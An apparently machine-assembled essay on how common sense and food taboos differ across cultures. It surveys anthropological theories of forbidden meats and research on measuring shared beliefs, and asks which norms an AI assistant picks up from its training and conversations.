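# Cultural differences in common sense and whose norms an AI assistant should learn

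## What common sense is and how an AI assistant acquires it

Common sense consists of the beliefs and judgments that people in a group hold and expect everyone else to hold without being told. Some of it concerns the physical world, such as the knowledge that water is wet and dropped plates break, and varies little from place to place. Much of the rest, including which animals people may eat and what a host owes a guest, is obvious only inside a particular society. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude depend on both kinds, because people almost never spell out everything an assistant needs to know to answer well.

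A user who asks an assistant to "plan a dinner for my colleagues" leaves most of the decisions to it. Chicken counts as food, and beef probably does too, but dog, horse and grasshopper are eaten in some places and unthinkable in others. The assistant must decide whether to ask the guests beforehand what they do not eat, whether wine is a courtesy or an offence, whether to invite husbands and wives, and who pays. It must also choose a time, and seven o'clock is late for dinner in Oslo and early in Madrid. Most people in Madrid would find a menu of roast pork and Rioja thoughtful, but it would probably insult guests in Karachi. An assistant that asked about every one of these points would be useless, so it has to assume some of the answers.

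AI researchers have usually meant the less contentious kind of common sense. Douglas Lenat and colleagues, quoted in *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*, described it as "the sort of knowledge that an encyclopedia would assume the reader knew". Their example, that an object cannot be in two places at once, is accepted everywhere. But what an encyclopedia can assume depends on who its readers are, and editors in Delhi and Dallas could assume quite different things about beef.

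A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave in a given situation, which people enforce through approval or disapproval. A food taboo is a rule against eating something that other people could safely eat. People who hold a taboo feel it as more than a matter of taste, in the way that recoiling at the idea of eating a dog is more than disliking liver. Culture is the beliefs, norms and habits that members of a group learn from one another and pass on. The group may be a nation, religion, region or profession, and most people belong to several such groups at once.

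What people do often differs from what they approve of. Most households throw away edible food, though few people in them would defend doing so. Some Muslims drink alcohol and some Hindus eat beef, often in communities that disapprove. A record of what the colleagues ate last month would help the host of the dinner predict their orders, but the host could not tell from it which dishes to serve all of them together without giving offence.

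### Learned belief that passes for plain fact

The best-known argument that common sense depends on culture, and not only on perception, comes from the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz. His 1975 essay "Common Sense as a Cultural System", cited here in its Spanish translation, *El sentido común como sistema cultural* (Geertz, 1994), uses rain and fire as examples. Nobody in their right mind doubts that rain makes people wet, but some people reject the claim that one ought to come in out of it, because they believe braving the elements is good for the character. Common sense combines the fact and the advice, so the advice comes to seem as certain as the fact.

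Food judgments have the same structure. People who avoid pork can accept that pigs have flesh and that the flesh is nourishing. People disagree about whether it is acceptable to eat, which "pork is food" implies even though it sounds like another factual observation.

According to Geertz, religion rests its case on revelation, science on method and ideology on moral passion, but people who appeal to common sense claim to have no theory at all, only life as anyone can see it. He treats that denial as one of the defining features of common sense. If common sense is an interpretation of experience, and not simply perception that everyone with sound senses shares, then it has a history, people can teach it and dispute it, and it can differ sharply from one culture to the next.

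The evidence comes from E. E. Evans-Pritchard, an anthropologist who lived among the Azande of central Africa. A boy stubbed his foot on a tree root, the wound festered, and he blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told him he had been careless. The boy answered that he had been watching for roots and that cuts normally heal fast, so something had to account for this one. A skilled potter whose pot cracked reasoned the same way, since he had chosen good clay, picked out the stones and abstained from sex the night before. When the potter later fell ill, Evans-Pritchard wondered aloud whether he had eaten too many bananas. The Azande replied that this was nonsense because bananas do not make people ill.

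Geertz is more interested in the everyday reasoning around the witchcraft than in the witchcraft itself, which is what a European reader notices. The Azande turned to witchcraft only when ordinary explanations failed. They blamed a beginner's broken pot on inexperience, and they blamed leprosy on witchcraft only if there had been no incest in the family, since they considered it common knowledge that incest caused leprosy. Because witchcraft explained the exceptions, they could keep their everyday rules. In the exchange about the bananas, both sides appealed to what anyone knows about fruit and stomachs.

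These cases show that a belief can be local and still feel like plain observation to the people who hold it. They do not show how much of common sense is local, and Geertz grants that rain is wet everywhere. A few conversations also cannot show how many Azande would have agreed about the bananas. Geertz writes as though a people shared their common sense, and researchers could check this by counting how many people hold a given belief.

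### How common it is

To measure common sense, the computational social scientists Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts first had to avoid a circular definition. People usually say that common sense is what all sensible people know, but *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from the pair's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (CSSLab), points out that the only sign that a person is sensible is that they have common sense. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) therefore made no assumption about who was sensible. They collected statements that somebody had put forward as obvious, or at least plausible, and asked a large number of people about them.

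The collection held 4,407 short statements in English. Some came from news articles, campaign emails and books of aphorisms, some from two databases of everyday knowledge that AI researchers had built, and the rest from online participants who wrote them on request. The raters were 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rated 50 statements drawn at random, so every statement received about 23 ratings. Raters said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would agree.

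The researchers used the answers to compute a score they call commonsensicality, which combines consensus and awareness. Consensus is twice the distance between the share of people who agree with a statement and one half, so an even split gives 0% and unanimity gives 100%, whether everyone accepts the statement or everyone rejects it. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict which side the majority is on. The score is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), so a statement scores high only if both are high. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) reuses the data and gives an example. Of 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed, which gives a consensus of 73%, and 21 expected others to agree, which gives an awareness of 95%. The statement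 is therefore 83% commonsensical.

People also receive scores. A person's consensus is the proportion of statements on which their answer matched the majority's, and their awareness is the proportion on which they correctly predicted the majority's answer. The two combine as they do for statements. The median score was about 70% for statements and 79% for people.

Those medians hide a lot of disagreement. Only 12 of 21 raters accepted that "eighty percent of success is showing up", a consensus of 14% for a saying that its users take to be self-evident. Statements of fact scored about nine points higher on average than statements of opinion, and statements about the physical world scored higher than statements about social life. This fits Geertz's distinction between knowing that rain is wet and knowing to shelter from it, although nine points is a modest gap. According to *Whiting and Watts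 (2024)*, Liu's (2024) seminar slides on the study, claims about technology, natural science and geography scored highest, and claims about philosophy, social science and religion scored lowest. CSSLab's project page reports that people also overestimated how many others agreed with them on religious statements. Many food rules are religious, so a host who relies on a sense of what everyone thinks may misjudge the rules that give most offence when broken.

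Two people can each agree with the majority on most statements but not on the same ones, so a high typical score doesn't show that people share the same beliefs. Whiting and Watts therefore added a collective measure, pq common sense, which is the largest fraction p of people who give the same responses on at least a fraction q of the claims. No rater could judge all 4,407 statements, so the researchers trained a statistical model on the 102,300 real ratings to predict the missing ones. They then searched for groups of matching people within a sample of 50 claims. According to Liu, only about 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. These figures are probably too high, because the prediction model tended to overstate agreement. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that each person's idea of common sense may be unique to them.

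*Commonsensicality*, CSSLab's summary of the study, reports surprisingly little difference between demographic groups such as races and political camps. But all except ten of the people the researchers recruited lived in the United States, and all of them worked in English. So although the study shows that common sense is patchy within one country, we can't conclude from it that countries differ little.

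The formula's result depends on which population is surveyed. Suppose that everyone in one society accepts "dogs are not food", everyone in a second society of equal size rejects it, and all of them know their neighbours' views. Within each society, the statement or its denial is perfect common sense and scores 100%. When the two societies are pooled, the score is zero. The second survey question has a related gap because it leaves each rater to decide who "most other people" are.

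### Four routes into an assistant

An AI assistant acquires norms from data and instructions. It is built on a language model, a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or fragment of a word, given the preceding text.

The first route is pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of web pages, books and other writing. Many recipes call for chicken without comment and very few call for dog, and the model's predictions come to reflect this without anyone entering a rule that chicken is food. Pretraining does not separately record whether people approve of a practice, and a restaurant review, a religious ruling and a joke about airline meals all adjust the same parameters. Writers also tend to leave out what their readers already know, which is what common sense consists of, and the people who write most online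 are not representative of people in general.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the more often people endorse a statement in the training text, the more likely a model is to endorse it too. To test how closely models' answers resemble human opinion, they asked 35 models released between 2022 and August 2025 the two survey questions, and treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would answer "yes". The best models' scores for the statements correlated with the human scores at 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two random halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.60. The models had thus learned part of the pattern of agreement among these American raters. However, all the models had been trained further after pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text alone.

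Human ratings are the second route. Annotators, the people whom developers pay or recruit to label or rate examples, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices and then adjust the assistant towards answers that score well. If the annotators think a considerate dinner plan always includes a vegetarian dish, the assistant will tend to include one. (The people who label datasets bring in judgments of their own in much the same way.)

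Such training may also make a model nearly certain of an answer that only a slim majority of people share. Human opinion on many of the statements was close to evenly divided, while most models gave "yes" a probability near 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible, since it pushes a model towards the single reply that earns the highest reward. They also found no clear relation between commonsensicality and popularity among 24 models rated on LMArena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, although with so few models they could have missed a moderate one.

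The third route is written principles. A developer sets out in a document how the assistant should behave, then trains the model on that document or uses it to criticise and grade the model's answers. Outsiders can read and contest the principles if the developer publishes them. But principles are general, so the assistant needs other knowledge to apply them. To follow an instruction to respect guests' religious beliefs, for example, it may need to know that gelatine often comes from pigs and that a pudding may contain it. It has to rely on what it learned from text and ratings, so any gaps in those sources affect how it applies the principle.

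The last route is the conversation itself. A user may write that two of the colleagues are Jains, members of an Indian religion whose followers avoid meat and, in many cases, onions and potatoes. The company that runs the service may also have placed its own instructions ahead of the user's message. Both shape the model's replies while they remain in the text it processes, but neither changes the model itself. This is the most specific evidence an assistant can get about the people at the table, but it is incomplete because users mention what they think needs saying. A host in Karachi would not specify "no pork", just as a host in Dallas would not specify "no dog". The assistant may also go too far in giving users what it thinks they want, a tendency known as sycophancy. After trying several rewordings on some of OpenAI's GPT models, Nguyen and colleagues judged that sycophancy was unlikely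 to explain their survey results.

The four routes can lead an assistant to plan different dinners. Its training text may make wine the default, its annotators may have preferred menus with a vegetarian option, its written principles may require respect for every faith, and the user may be writing in English from Jakarta without mentioning any of this. What "everyone knows" could differ between the world's majority, the majority of those who wrote the text, the guests' own communities and the person asking. When they disagree, whose judgment should the assistant treat as obvious?

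## Why one animal counts as food and another does not

Every society excludes many nourishing things from what it considers food. A healthy adult can digest beef, pork, horse, dog and locust, but very few people grow up thinking of all five as food.

Price (2026), in *Food Taboos in Archaeology*, describes an evening in Jordan when an excavation team compared the strangest things they had eaten while roasting a lizard that their driver had shot. Price had tried guinea pig, a colleague had tried camel, and an American student listed cat, squirrel, snake and raccoon. Nobody minded until the student added dog. The Jordanian co-director, who was poking at the lizard, said that he could understand eating cat but that eating dog was disgusting.

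Well over a billion people observe a taboo on pork. *Introduction* (Staples and Klein, 2016), which opens a collection of studies on meat, estimates that China alone eats more than half of the world's pork. Beef is ordinary in Texas and unacceptable to many Hindus. French butchers sell horsemeat, but Britain had a scandal in 2013 when tests found it in products labelled as beef. Most Europeans think of insects as vermin, while many people in Mexico and Thailand cook them. The food laws of the Hebrew Bible ban most insects but allow locusts, crickets and grasshoppers.

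The animals' abilities do not explain these differences. Pigs are arguably more intelligent than dogs, and cows remember individual people for years, according to an article in Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities. People may also use an animal they do not eat, and some members of a group may eat an animal that others do not. The Desana of Brazil had a taboo on tapir meat, but they hunted tapirs and smoked the meat to trade with their neighbours. Among the Nukak of the Amazon, only men eat white-lipped peccary.

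Most of the disputed foods are animals. Serpell (2011), in *One Man's Meat*, notes that meat is the most prized kind of food in most cultures and also by far the most likely to be taboo, and that the choice of forbidden animal "varies unpredictably from culture to culture". Anthropologists have argued for more than a century about the reasons for that choice. One camp explains it by what the animals mean to people, and the other by the resources needed to keep them.

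### Animals that fit no class

The most famous account based on meaning is by the British anthropologist Mary Douglas, who set out in *Purity and Danger* (1966) to explain the lists of clean and unclean animals in Leviticus, the third book of the Hebrew Bible. The lists look haphazard. The camel, the hare and the rock badger are unclean, and so are some locusts but not others. Older commentators had explained the animals one at a time. The weasel, for example, stood for malicious gossip because people believed that it conceived through the ear and gave birth through the mouth. Douglas wanted one idea that covered the whole list. She objected that if each animal needs its own explanation, there is no limit to how many a commentator could invent.

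Douglas found the explanation for the dietary rules in the command to be holy, which accompanies them. The Hebrew root of "holy" means "set apart", and she argues from other parts of the law that it also means whole and unmixed. A priest must have no bodily blemish. Farmers must not breed cattle with a different kind or sow two kinds of seed in one field, and nobody may wear cloth made of two materials. On this reading, holiness requires every creature to belong fully to its class and the classes to stay separate.

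The classes come from the creation story, which divides the world into earth, water and sky. The animals proper to each have their own way of moving: birds fly with two wings, fish swim with fins and scales, and land animals walk, hop or jump on four legs. Creatures without the right features for their element are unclean, such as eels, which live in water but are not properly fish. Animals that swarm or creep move in a way that belongs to no element, so they don't fit the scheme. People may eat a locust that hops, because it moves as a land animal should, but not one that crawls.

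The pig fails a different test. The Israelites lived off cattle, sheep and goats, which have cloven hooves and chew the cud, and these became the model of proper meat. Wild goats and antelopes share both features, so hunters could eat them too. The pig has the hoof but does not chew the cud. Douglas points out that this is the only reason the Bible gives for avoiding it, and that the text contains nothing about its dirty habits. She suggests that the pig was originally unclean solely because of "its failure as a wild boar to get into the antelope class". (She puts the camel in the same position, although in the verses she quotes its fault is the opposite one. It chews the cud but does not part the hoof.)

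This account improves on the gossiping weasel because a few principles cover dozens of animals. Douglas would have expected the law to class penguins as unclean had they lived in the Near East, since they are birds that cannot fly. The best available test would have been to check whether the forbidden birds in Leviticus were all misfits. She could not do this, because Leviticus names about twenty of them without describing them, and the translations are too uncertain.

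Douglas's explanation is also easier to apply after the fact than before. She classifies livestock by hooves and cud and all other animals by movement, and she took both criteria from the list she was explaining. Almost any animal is odd in some respect, so a reader who already knows which ones are forbidden can usually find the oddity. People also don't always shun an animal that fits no class. In the same book, Douglas describes the pangolin, a scaly mammal that climbs trees and bears its young one at a time, as humans do. The Lele of central Africa, whom she studied in the field, made it the centre of a fertility cult whose initiates ate it with reverence. An animal that fits no class may get special treatment, but we can't use the theory to predict whether people will abhor it or worship it.

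Price thinks it far more likely that the biblical writers were rationalising an avoidance that already existed, and that they turned to hooves and cud because those were traits a creator had given the animals. Most Israelites may not have followed the rules anyway. Catfish are unclean because they have no scales, but their remains are plentiful at sites in the region until the Persian period, which ended in the fourth century BC. The classification could therefore have been common sense to priests long before other people accepted it.

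Douglas abandoned her explanation of the food laws, calling it "a major mistake" in a new preface to the book in 2002. She now argued that the laws modelled the body on the altar, so Israelites ate only the kinds of land animal that they could sacrifice, which were those that depended on herdsmen. In her new view, the other animals were not impure, and it was harming them that was abominable. God protects the pig under this reading, whereas her earlier explanation treated it as a defective cow. Deuteronomy fits this reading less well, because its parallel list also allows deer and gazelle, which no herdsman keeps.

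Scholars disagree about how much of her first interpretation Mary Douglas should have given up. *Mary Douglas et la Bible*, an article in a French anthropology journal, treats her late work as a break with her earlier work, influenced by the biblical scholar Jacob Milgrom. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Endnote 30* judges her first interpretation closer to the reality of ancient Israelite society and notes that order remained important to her throughout. Her very different readings of the same verses suggest that the verses do not settle the matter.

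### Animals too close to eat

Douglas's argument cannot explain why the English do not eat Labradors, because a Labrador is not an anomalous animal. Edmund Leach, another British anthropologist, offered an explanation in a 1964 essay on animal names and insults. He thought that people place both animals and other people at varying distances from themselves, and that the two scales run in parallel. According to the online study notes *Animal Categories and Verbal Abuse by Edmund Leach Review* (2022), the scale for people runs from sister to cousin, neighbour and stranger, and the scale for animals runs from pet to livestock, game and remote wild beast.

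Leach matched rules about sex with rules about eating by placing people and animals on a scale from close to remote. A sister is forbidden as a partner, and a pet is forbidden as meat. Sex with cousins may be tolerated but marriage is not, and people eat livestock only once castration has made it non-sexual. Neighbours are marriageable, and game is fully edible. Strangers and lions are the most remote, and people neither take such strangers as partners nor eat lions. The edible animals therefore lie in the middle of the scale.

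The two ends of this scale are more convincing than the middle. Farmers castrate bullocks, but the English also eat hens, ewes and worn-out dairy cows, which are not castrated. The rabbit is a pet, a farm animal and game. A family may keep one rabbit as a pet and eat another, which suggests that distance sometimes depends on a person's relationship with an individual animal and not on its species.

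Stanley Tambiah, an anthropologist born in Sri Lanka, tested the idea in a village in north-eastern Thailand and published the results in 1969. He found a common pattern in the villagers' rules about marriage, the rooms of the house and the eating of animals. They kept buffaloes beneath the house and ate buffalo at feasts, but for its own ceremonies a family was supposed to get an animal from another household, much as it looked outside the house for its children's husbands and wives. Dogs had the run of the house and were not eaten. The English also live closely with dogs and don't eat them, but they love their dogs, while the villagers despised theirs for eating excrement and mating with their own kin. The Jordanian archaeologist's reaction complicates the idea further, since many Muslims regard dogs as unclean and keep them out of the house.

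In *Culture and Practical Reason*, the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins (1978) disputes the belief that people in modern economies choose their food rationally while other people follow symbols. He argues that Americans rank cattle, pigs, horses and dogs by how much each takes part in human company, and that the more an animal resembles a member of society, the less edible they consider it. Dogs live in the house, have names and count as family. Horses also have names, but they work for people as servants do. Pigs and cattle mostly have no names, though pigs live nearer the farmhouse and eat its scraps, and Americans consider pork slightly less respectable than beef.

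Sahlins found the same order among the cuts of a single animal. *Cows and Cannibalism* (2008), a student's commentary on his chapter, discusses his example of tongue, which is cheap, and steak, which is expensive. A cow has only one tongue and yields a great deal of steak, so tongue ought to cost more if supply and nourishment set the price. Americans use the same words for a cow's tongue, heart and kidneys as for their own, whereas "steak" and "sirloin" have no such association with the human body. A rancher can calculate profit and loss, but only after customers have decided that steak is the best part of a cow and that dogs are not food.

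Goose liver is an exception, since it shares its name with a human organ and costs more than most steak. A larger problem is that the ranking does not show whether the relationship with an animal or the refusal to eat it came first. Americans may refuse to eat dogs because dogs are family, or they may feel free to treat dogs as family because they were never going to eat them. Staples and Klein introduce a study of farmers in rural Wales that supports the view that relationships come first, since the farmers often decided whether to eat a particular animal while raising it. Members of an ashram in the same small area had very different ideas about animals, so even neighbours did not share one ranking.

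People can also feel close to animals that don't live near them. The Nukak avoid tapir and deer because they believe these animals are like people and carry the spirits of their ancestors, so that killing one amounts to killing an ancestor. This fits Sahlins's principle well, but an outsider would have to know what the Nukak believe about tapirs before using the principle to predict the taboo, and anyone who knew that would have little need for the prediction.

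The French sociologist Claude Fischler started instead from the act of swallowing, which he called incorporation in a 1988 essay. Food crosses the boundary between the world and the self, and people feel that they take on some of its moral and physical properties. What people eat therefore helps make them who they are, and a wrong choice threatens their identity as well as their health. Price collects cases that fit this idea. Among the Ndembu of Zambia, boys undergoing initiation could not eat zebra, striped mice or other animals with striped or spotted coats, because people believed that eating them would cause leprosy. The Huaulu of eastern Indonesia expected forbidden meat to bring on skin diseases, and their ethnographer, Valerio Valeri, thought that the diseases resembled the skins of the animals concerned.

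Fischler's idea helps explain why people will wear pigskin gloves or sell tapir meat but refuse to eat either animal. It is much less useful for predicting which animals they will avoid. If people acquire an animal's properties by eating it, they have as much reason to eat a brave animal as to avoid a dirty one, and some hunters say they take in the life force of their prey.

### What an animal is worth alive

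Marvin Harris, an American anthropologist, thought his colleagues were wrong to start with the meanings of food customs. He believed that customs last when their practical benefits exceed their drawbacks, and that the meanings come afterwards. He made his name with his work on India's cattle, which economists and officials then treated as a textbook case of religion wasting resources, because hungry people were surrounded by cows they would not eat. Harris argued in *The Cultural Ecology of India's Sacred Cattle* that these critics had overlooked what the animals provide, including ploughing, milk, dung, hides and even some beef, and what it would cost to replace them.

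The cow's most important role is in ploughing, because a farmer who has to prepare the ground when the monsoon arrives needs a pair of oxen, and oxen come from cows. Even a scrawny cow that gives almost no milk may still produce a calf. Her dung fertilises the fields and fuels the cooking fire, and she lives largely on straw and roadside grass that people cannot eat. When she dies, members of low-ranking castes take the hide and often the meat. In *Cows, Pigs, Wars and Witches* (1974), Harris counted about 60 million farms in India and only 80 million draught animals, though two per farm would have required 120 million. During a drought, a family would be strongly tempted to eat its cow. The taboo protected families from doing so and having nothing to plough with when the rains came back.

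Some of the evidence is impressive. The folklorist Frank Korom, reviewing the controversy, quotes Stewart Odend'hal, who had studied village cattle in West Bengal and firmly believed that villagers managed them efficiently given the constraints of the environment. Harris also compared what farmers said with what happened to their calves. In the far southern state of Kerala, where farmers had little use for oxen, they told him they would never shorten an animal's life, yet male calves died at almost twice the rate of females. In the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, where farmers needed oxen for ploughing, oxen outnumbered cows. Both places had the same rule against killing, but farmers evidently fed the calves of the sex they needed and neglected the others.

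According to Khanna, the Indian historian D. N. Jha connected the cow's growing sanctity with the shift from herding to settled agriculture, which made cattle more useful for farm work. This timing gives Harris's explanation some support, but the shift coincided with new religious teaching against violence, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Harris explained the Near Eastern pig by the same method. According to another article in Hektoen International, he began with cud-chewing, which had also interested Douglas, but treated it as a fact about digestion. Cattle, sheep and goats can live on grass and straw, which people cannot use as food. They also supply wool, leather and labour, and suit a nomadic life. The pig eats much the same food as its owner, needs shade and water in a hot, dry country, and provides little except meat. Harris thought that because pork is delicious, families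 would have been tempted to raise pigs anyway, and that a complete ban was simpler than leaving it to their judgment.

In *Good to Eat* (1985), Marvin Harris also argued that an animal's usefulness while alive determines whether people who don't eat it consider it holy or filthy. People revere the cow because she is more valuable alive than dead. They come to see the pig as filthy when raising it for meat takes too many resources, because it has no other use. He extended the argument to dogs, which he thought people eat where other meat is scarce and dogs aren't needed for hunting or protection.

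Sahlins and Harris quarrelled in print over whether a shortage of meat explained Aztec cannibalism. Harris answered in The New York Review of Books that the puzzle was why the Aztecs sacrificed and ate more people than anyone else. He argued that the Valley of Mexico had run out of large game and had no herd animals, and that the Aztecs could not raise enough birds and dogs to make up the difference. Whether or not he was right, the question is a good one, because a theory that compares societies is easier to disprove than one that interprets them one at a time.

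### The same animals under both accounts

Pigs are the best case for comparing the two approaches because archaeologists can count their bones. Pig-keeping declined in the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean coast and its hinterland, during the third and second millennia BC, hundreds of years before anyone wrote the biblical ban. Price, who is generally a harsh critic of Harris, suspects that it declined because pigs gave no wool and pulled no ploughs, which is close to half of Harris's argument. But people in Egypt and Mesopotamia, where the climate was no better for pigs, went on raising them, often in large numbers.

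In cities of the Philistines, a people with ancestors from the Aegean, pigs account for 10 to 20% of the animal remains from between the twelfth and tenth centuries BC. Israelite cities such as Lachish, less than 20 kilometres away, have almost none. The two peoples had the same rainfall and much the same land, so ecology cannot be the whole explanation. Avoiding pork may have begun for practical reasons, but it had become a way of telling them apart. The taboo grew stronger under Greek and Roman rule, when the rulers loved pork and Roman satirists mocked the Jews for refusing it. By then pork had become the most important forbidden food, although Leviticus treats it as no worse than camel or hare.

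This history is also a problem for Douglas. The pig's feet and stomach were the same in 1000 BC as in AD 100, so they cannot explain why avoiding pork came to matter so much more. She had conceded much to the practical camp in 1966, when she agreed that the rules were a generalisation from what herdsmen already ate, a claim Harris could have accepted.

In 1978, Paul Diener and Eugene Robkin argued that the Islamic ban on pork came from early Islamic states' efforts to control what peasants produced, and rejected the claim that pigs were an ecological menace. Diener and his colleagues similarly argued that the hunger and crowding that made every ox precious in India were left over from centuries of imperial and colonial rule, and that Harris had mistaken the results of exploitation for a wise adaptation to nature. The geographer Frederick Simoons argued that Harris had underrated religion,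 above all the Hindu, Buddhist and Jain teaching of non-violence, which had its own history and influenced how people kept their herds. More than three decades after the dispute began, Korom saw no end to it.

Harris's critics were right that usefulness alone does not make an animal sacred. Farmers in Europe and China ploughed with oxen for centuries without treating cattle as sacred. But useful animals sometimes receive extra protection. A Japanese edict of 1688 imposed 70 days of ritual defilement on anyone who touched the corpse of a pig, dog or deer, and 150 days for cattle and horses, which were worth more as working animals.

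Later changes in Indian farming offer a test of Harris's explanation. Seminar's *Bovine politics* reports that farmers no longer want to rear cows. Between 2003 and 2012, annual growth in the number of young females slowed from 1.51% to 0.94% among indigenous cattle and from 8.08% to 5.05% among crossbreeds, while for buffaloes it rose from 2.12% to 3.13%. Farmers adjusted their herds as costs changed, as Harris would have expected, but the rule against slaughter did not weaken as cows became less useful. Most of the country still has laws against slaughtering them. Attitudes also vary among Indians. Staples describes beef as a mark of cosmopolitan sophistication in some settings and as defilement in others.

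When machines replaced horses on farms and in cities, horses became cheaper to eat and, for many owners, more of a companion. By Harris's reasoning, people should then have become more willing to eat them, and by Sahlins's, less willing. Harris's prediction held in France and Sahlins's in England. Pope Gregory III had banned horsemeat in 732, and the Church associated it with paganism, although people in Denmark and Ireland occasionally ate it for centuries afterwards. In the nineteenth century the French army vet Émile Decroix campaigned to bring it back. He argued that throwing away good meat was wasteful while the poor went without, and that owners would treat their horses better if they could sell them to a butcher. He persuaded many of the French. Campaigners in England held horsemeat banquets in 1868, but the taboo survived there. Both countries had cavalry, racehorses and hungry people,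 and an observer in 1860 could not have used either theory to predict which one would accept horsemeat.

Both theories explain why the Israelites could eat locusts, so locusts cannot show which is right. Douglas says locusts were allowed because they hop, while Harris thought insects were worth eating when they swarmed in large enough numbers to justify the effort of collecting them. Each explanation fits a fact its author already knew. A crawling insect that swarmed in huge numbers would have distinguished the theories, because Douglas would expect the Israelites to ban it and Harris would expect them to gather it for food.

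Tasmania is a harder case for Harris. People on the island ate a great deal of fish until about 5,000 years ago and had stopped entirely by 3,800 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians refused fish with scales, though they still ate shellfish, seals and seabirds. The archaeologist Rhys Jones proposed that the taboo had made them give up a valuable food, and few of his colleagues believe that giving it up helped them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggested instead that a small, isolated population had lost the skill of making hooks and nets. If so, the taboo came later, and people came to refuse on principle a food they could no longer catch. Price sees a resemblance to the pig, which people in the Levant probably stopped eating before anyone objected to it, though neither history is certain.

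Price objects to practical explanations in general because an ingenious person can find a use for any custom, and a benefit is not the same as a cause. The objection also applies to symbolic explanations, since an ingenious person can find a meaning for any custom too.

### Rules that come in sets

Douglas insisted that another culture's food rules cannot be interpreted one at a time, because each rule depends on the others. This claim outlasted her interpretation of the pig taboo. *The Semiotics of Tabooed Food* (Urban, 1981) applies the claim by studying the relations between the forbidden classes of animal, and between the groups of people who observe the taboos, without asking what is special about any single species.

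Archaeologists identified 7,039 fish remains at four ancient sites in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Only three belonged to the Patagonian blennie, a large fish that swims close to the shore and should have been easy to catch. Nothing about the fish itself explains why there were so few. But fishing from the shore was women's work, and in the men's initiation ceremony, which celebrated their power over women, men painted themselves to represent various animals, including the blennie. The archaeologists Dánae Fiore and Atilio Zangrando concluded that women could not handle the fish because it belonged to the men. This is an informed guess, since it relies on ceremonies recorded long after many of the fish had been caught, but nobody could have reached it by studying the blennie alone.

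Rules may also fit together by assigning different foods to different people. In the north of the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, boiled food is taboo for chiefs, but only chiefs may eat stingray and flatfish. A visitor who saw a chief eating stingray might wrongly conclude that most islanders consider it food.

The cesspits of Amsterdam's old Jewish quarter held evidence of a more ordinary set of rules. F. Gerard Ijzereef analysed more than 100,000 animal remains from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and matched many of the pits to individual houses. Pits where pigs made up less than 1% of the bones also contained no eels, shellfish, or hind legs of cattle or sheep. Many Jews avoided the hind legs because Jewish law forbids eating the sciatic nerve. Someone could have predicted all of these gaps from knowing that a family kept the Jewish food laws, but not from knowing only that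 it ate no pork, since many Muslims avoid pork but eat prawns. Even the full set of rules would have led to wrong predictions about one wealthy Jewish household, whose rubbish contained rabbit and lobster.

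## How food rules are learned and why arbitrary ones last

People do not learn their society's food rules from theories such as Douglas's or Harris's, though these may explain why the rules exist. A child in Dallas probably never hears an argument against eating dogs. She sees what adults cook and how they react to a story about somebody who ate dog. By the time she is old enough to ask for a reason, she no longer feels she needs one, and the wrongness seems to be a property of the meat itself.

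### How a rule becomes a feeling

Chili peppers show how much learning can change what a food feels like. They contain capsaicin, which activates a pain channel that also responds to high temperatures. Babies reject it, and mothers in some societies put it on their breasts to wean them, yet about a quarter of the world's adults routinely eat chili. Joseph Henrich describes research by the psychologist Paul Rozin in an extract in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* Children in the highlands of Mexico came to like chili gradually and without pressure, because they wanted to be like people they admired. They learned to feel the burning as pleasure.

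People can also learn to find a harmless food unpleasant without anyone deliberately teaching them. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, people and other animals prefer sights, tastes and smells they have met before, and unexpected events tend to upset them. The behaviour a group approves of is also, on average, the behaviour its members see most often. Someone who watches a person eat an unfamiliar meal therefore feels uneasy and is likely to be less friendly than if the meal were familiar. The eater can learn from that coldness even if the observer had no rule in mind.

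Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Plenty of people in Oslo who have never eaten kangaroo would happily try it but would not try dog. In a 1983 article, April Fallon and Paul Rozin separated four reasons people refuse to eat something. The first is distaste, as when a person finds black coffee too bitter. The second is danger, as when somebody with a peanut allergy loves the taste of peanuts but refuses them to avoid a reaction. The third is inappropriateness, which applies to things like grass and paper that people do not class as food, though few feel strongly about them. The fourth is disgust, a reaction to what a thing is or where it has been, which most Americans feel toward cockroaches.

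People who are disgusted by a food usually expect it to taste vile, even if they have never tasted it, and feel that it spoils whatever it touches. In a later experiment, Rozin and other colleagues dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice. Volunteers liked the juice much less afterwards, even though they knew the insect carried no germs. Someone who dislikes coffee can easily accept that this is a matter of personal taste, but disgust feels more like a fact about the food, so a person who feels it may have trouble believing that other people sincerely do not.

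Fallon and Rozin's four grounds for rejecting food explain why people in Dallas refuse dog meat better than they explain why people in Karachi refuse pork. Some people who grew up without pork find it revolting, but others think bacon smells wonderful and refuse it because they believe God has forbidden it. The scheme has no obvious place for this second group.

Meat is often taboo, and disgust may help explain why. Daniel Fessler and Carlos David Navarrete found this pattern in the 78 cultures they compared for *Meat Is Good to Taboo* (2003). They argued that animal foods disgust people more easily than plants do because meat is more likely to carry disease. A few people's disgust can then become a rule for everyone. Children who see others recoil from a food acquire the aversion, people who feel it dislike watching anyone eat the food, and people come to think that everyone ought to do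 what most people do.

This theory predicts that a society is more likely to ban an animal than a vegetable, but not which animal. Pregnant women often feel an aversion to meat, and their societies often have taboos on it. *Food taboos during pregnancy*, a meta-analysis of pregnancy taboos in different cultures, cautions that this is not enough to show that the aversion produced the taboos or fully explains them.

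### A rule that works for reasons its followers do not know

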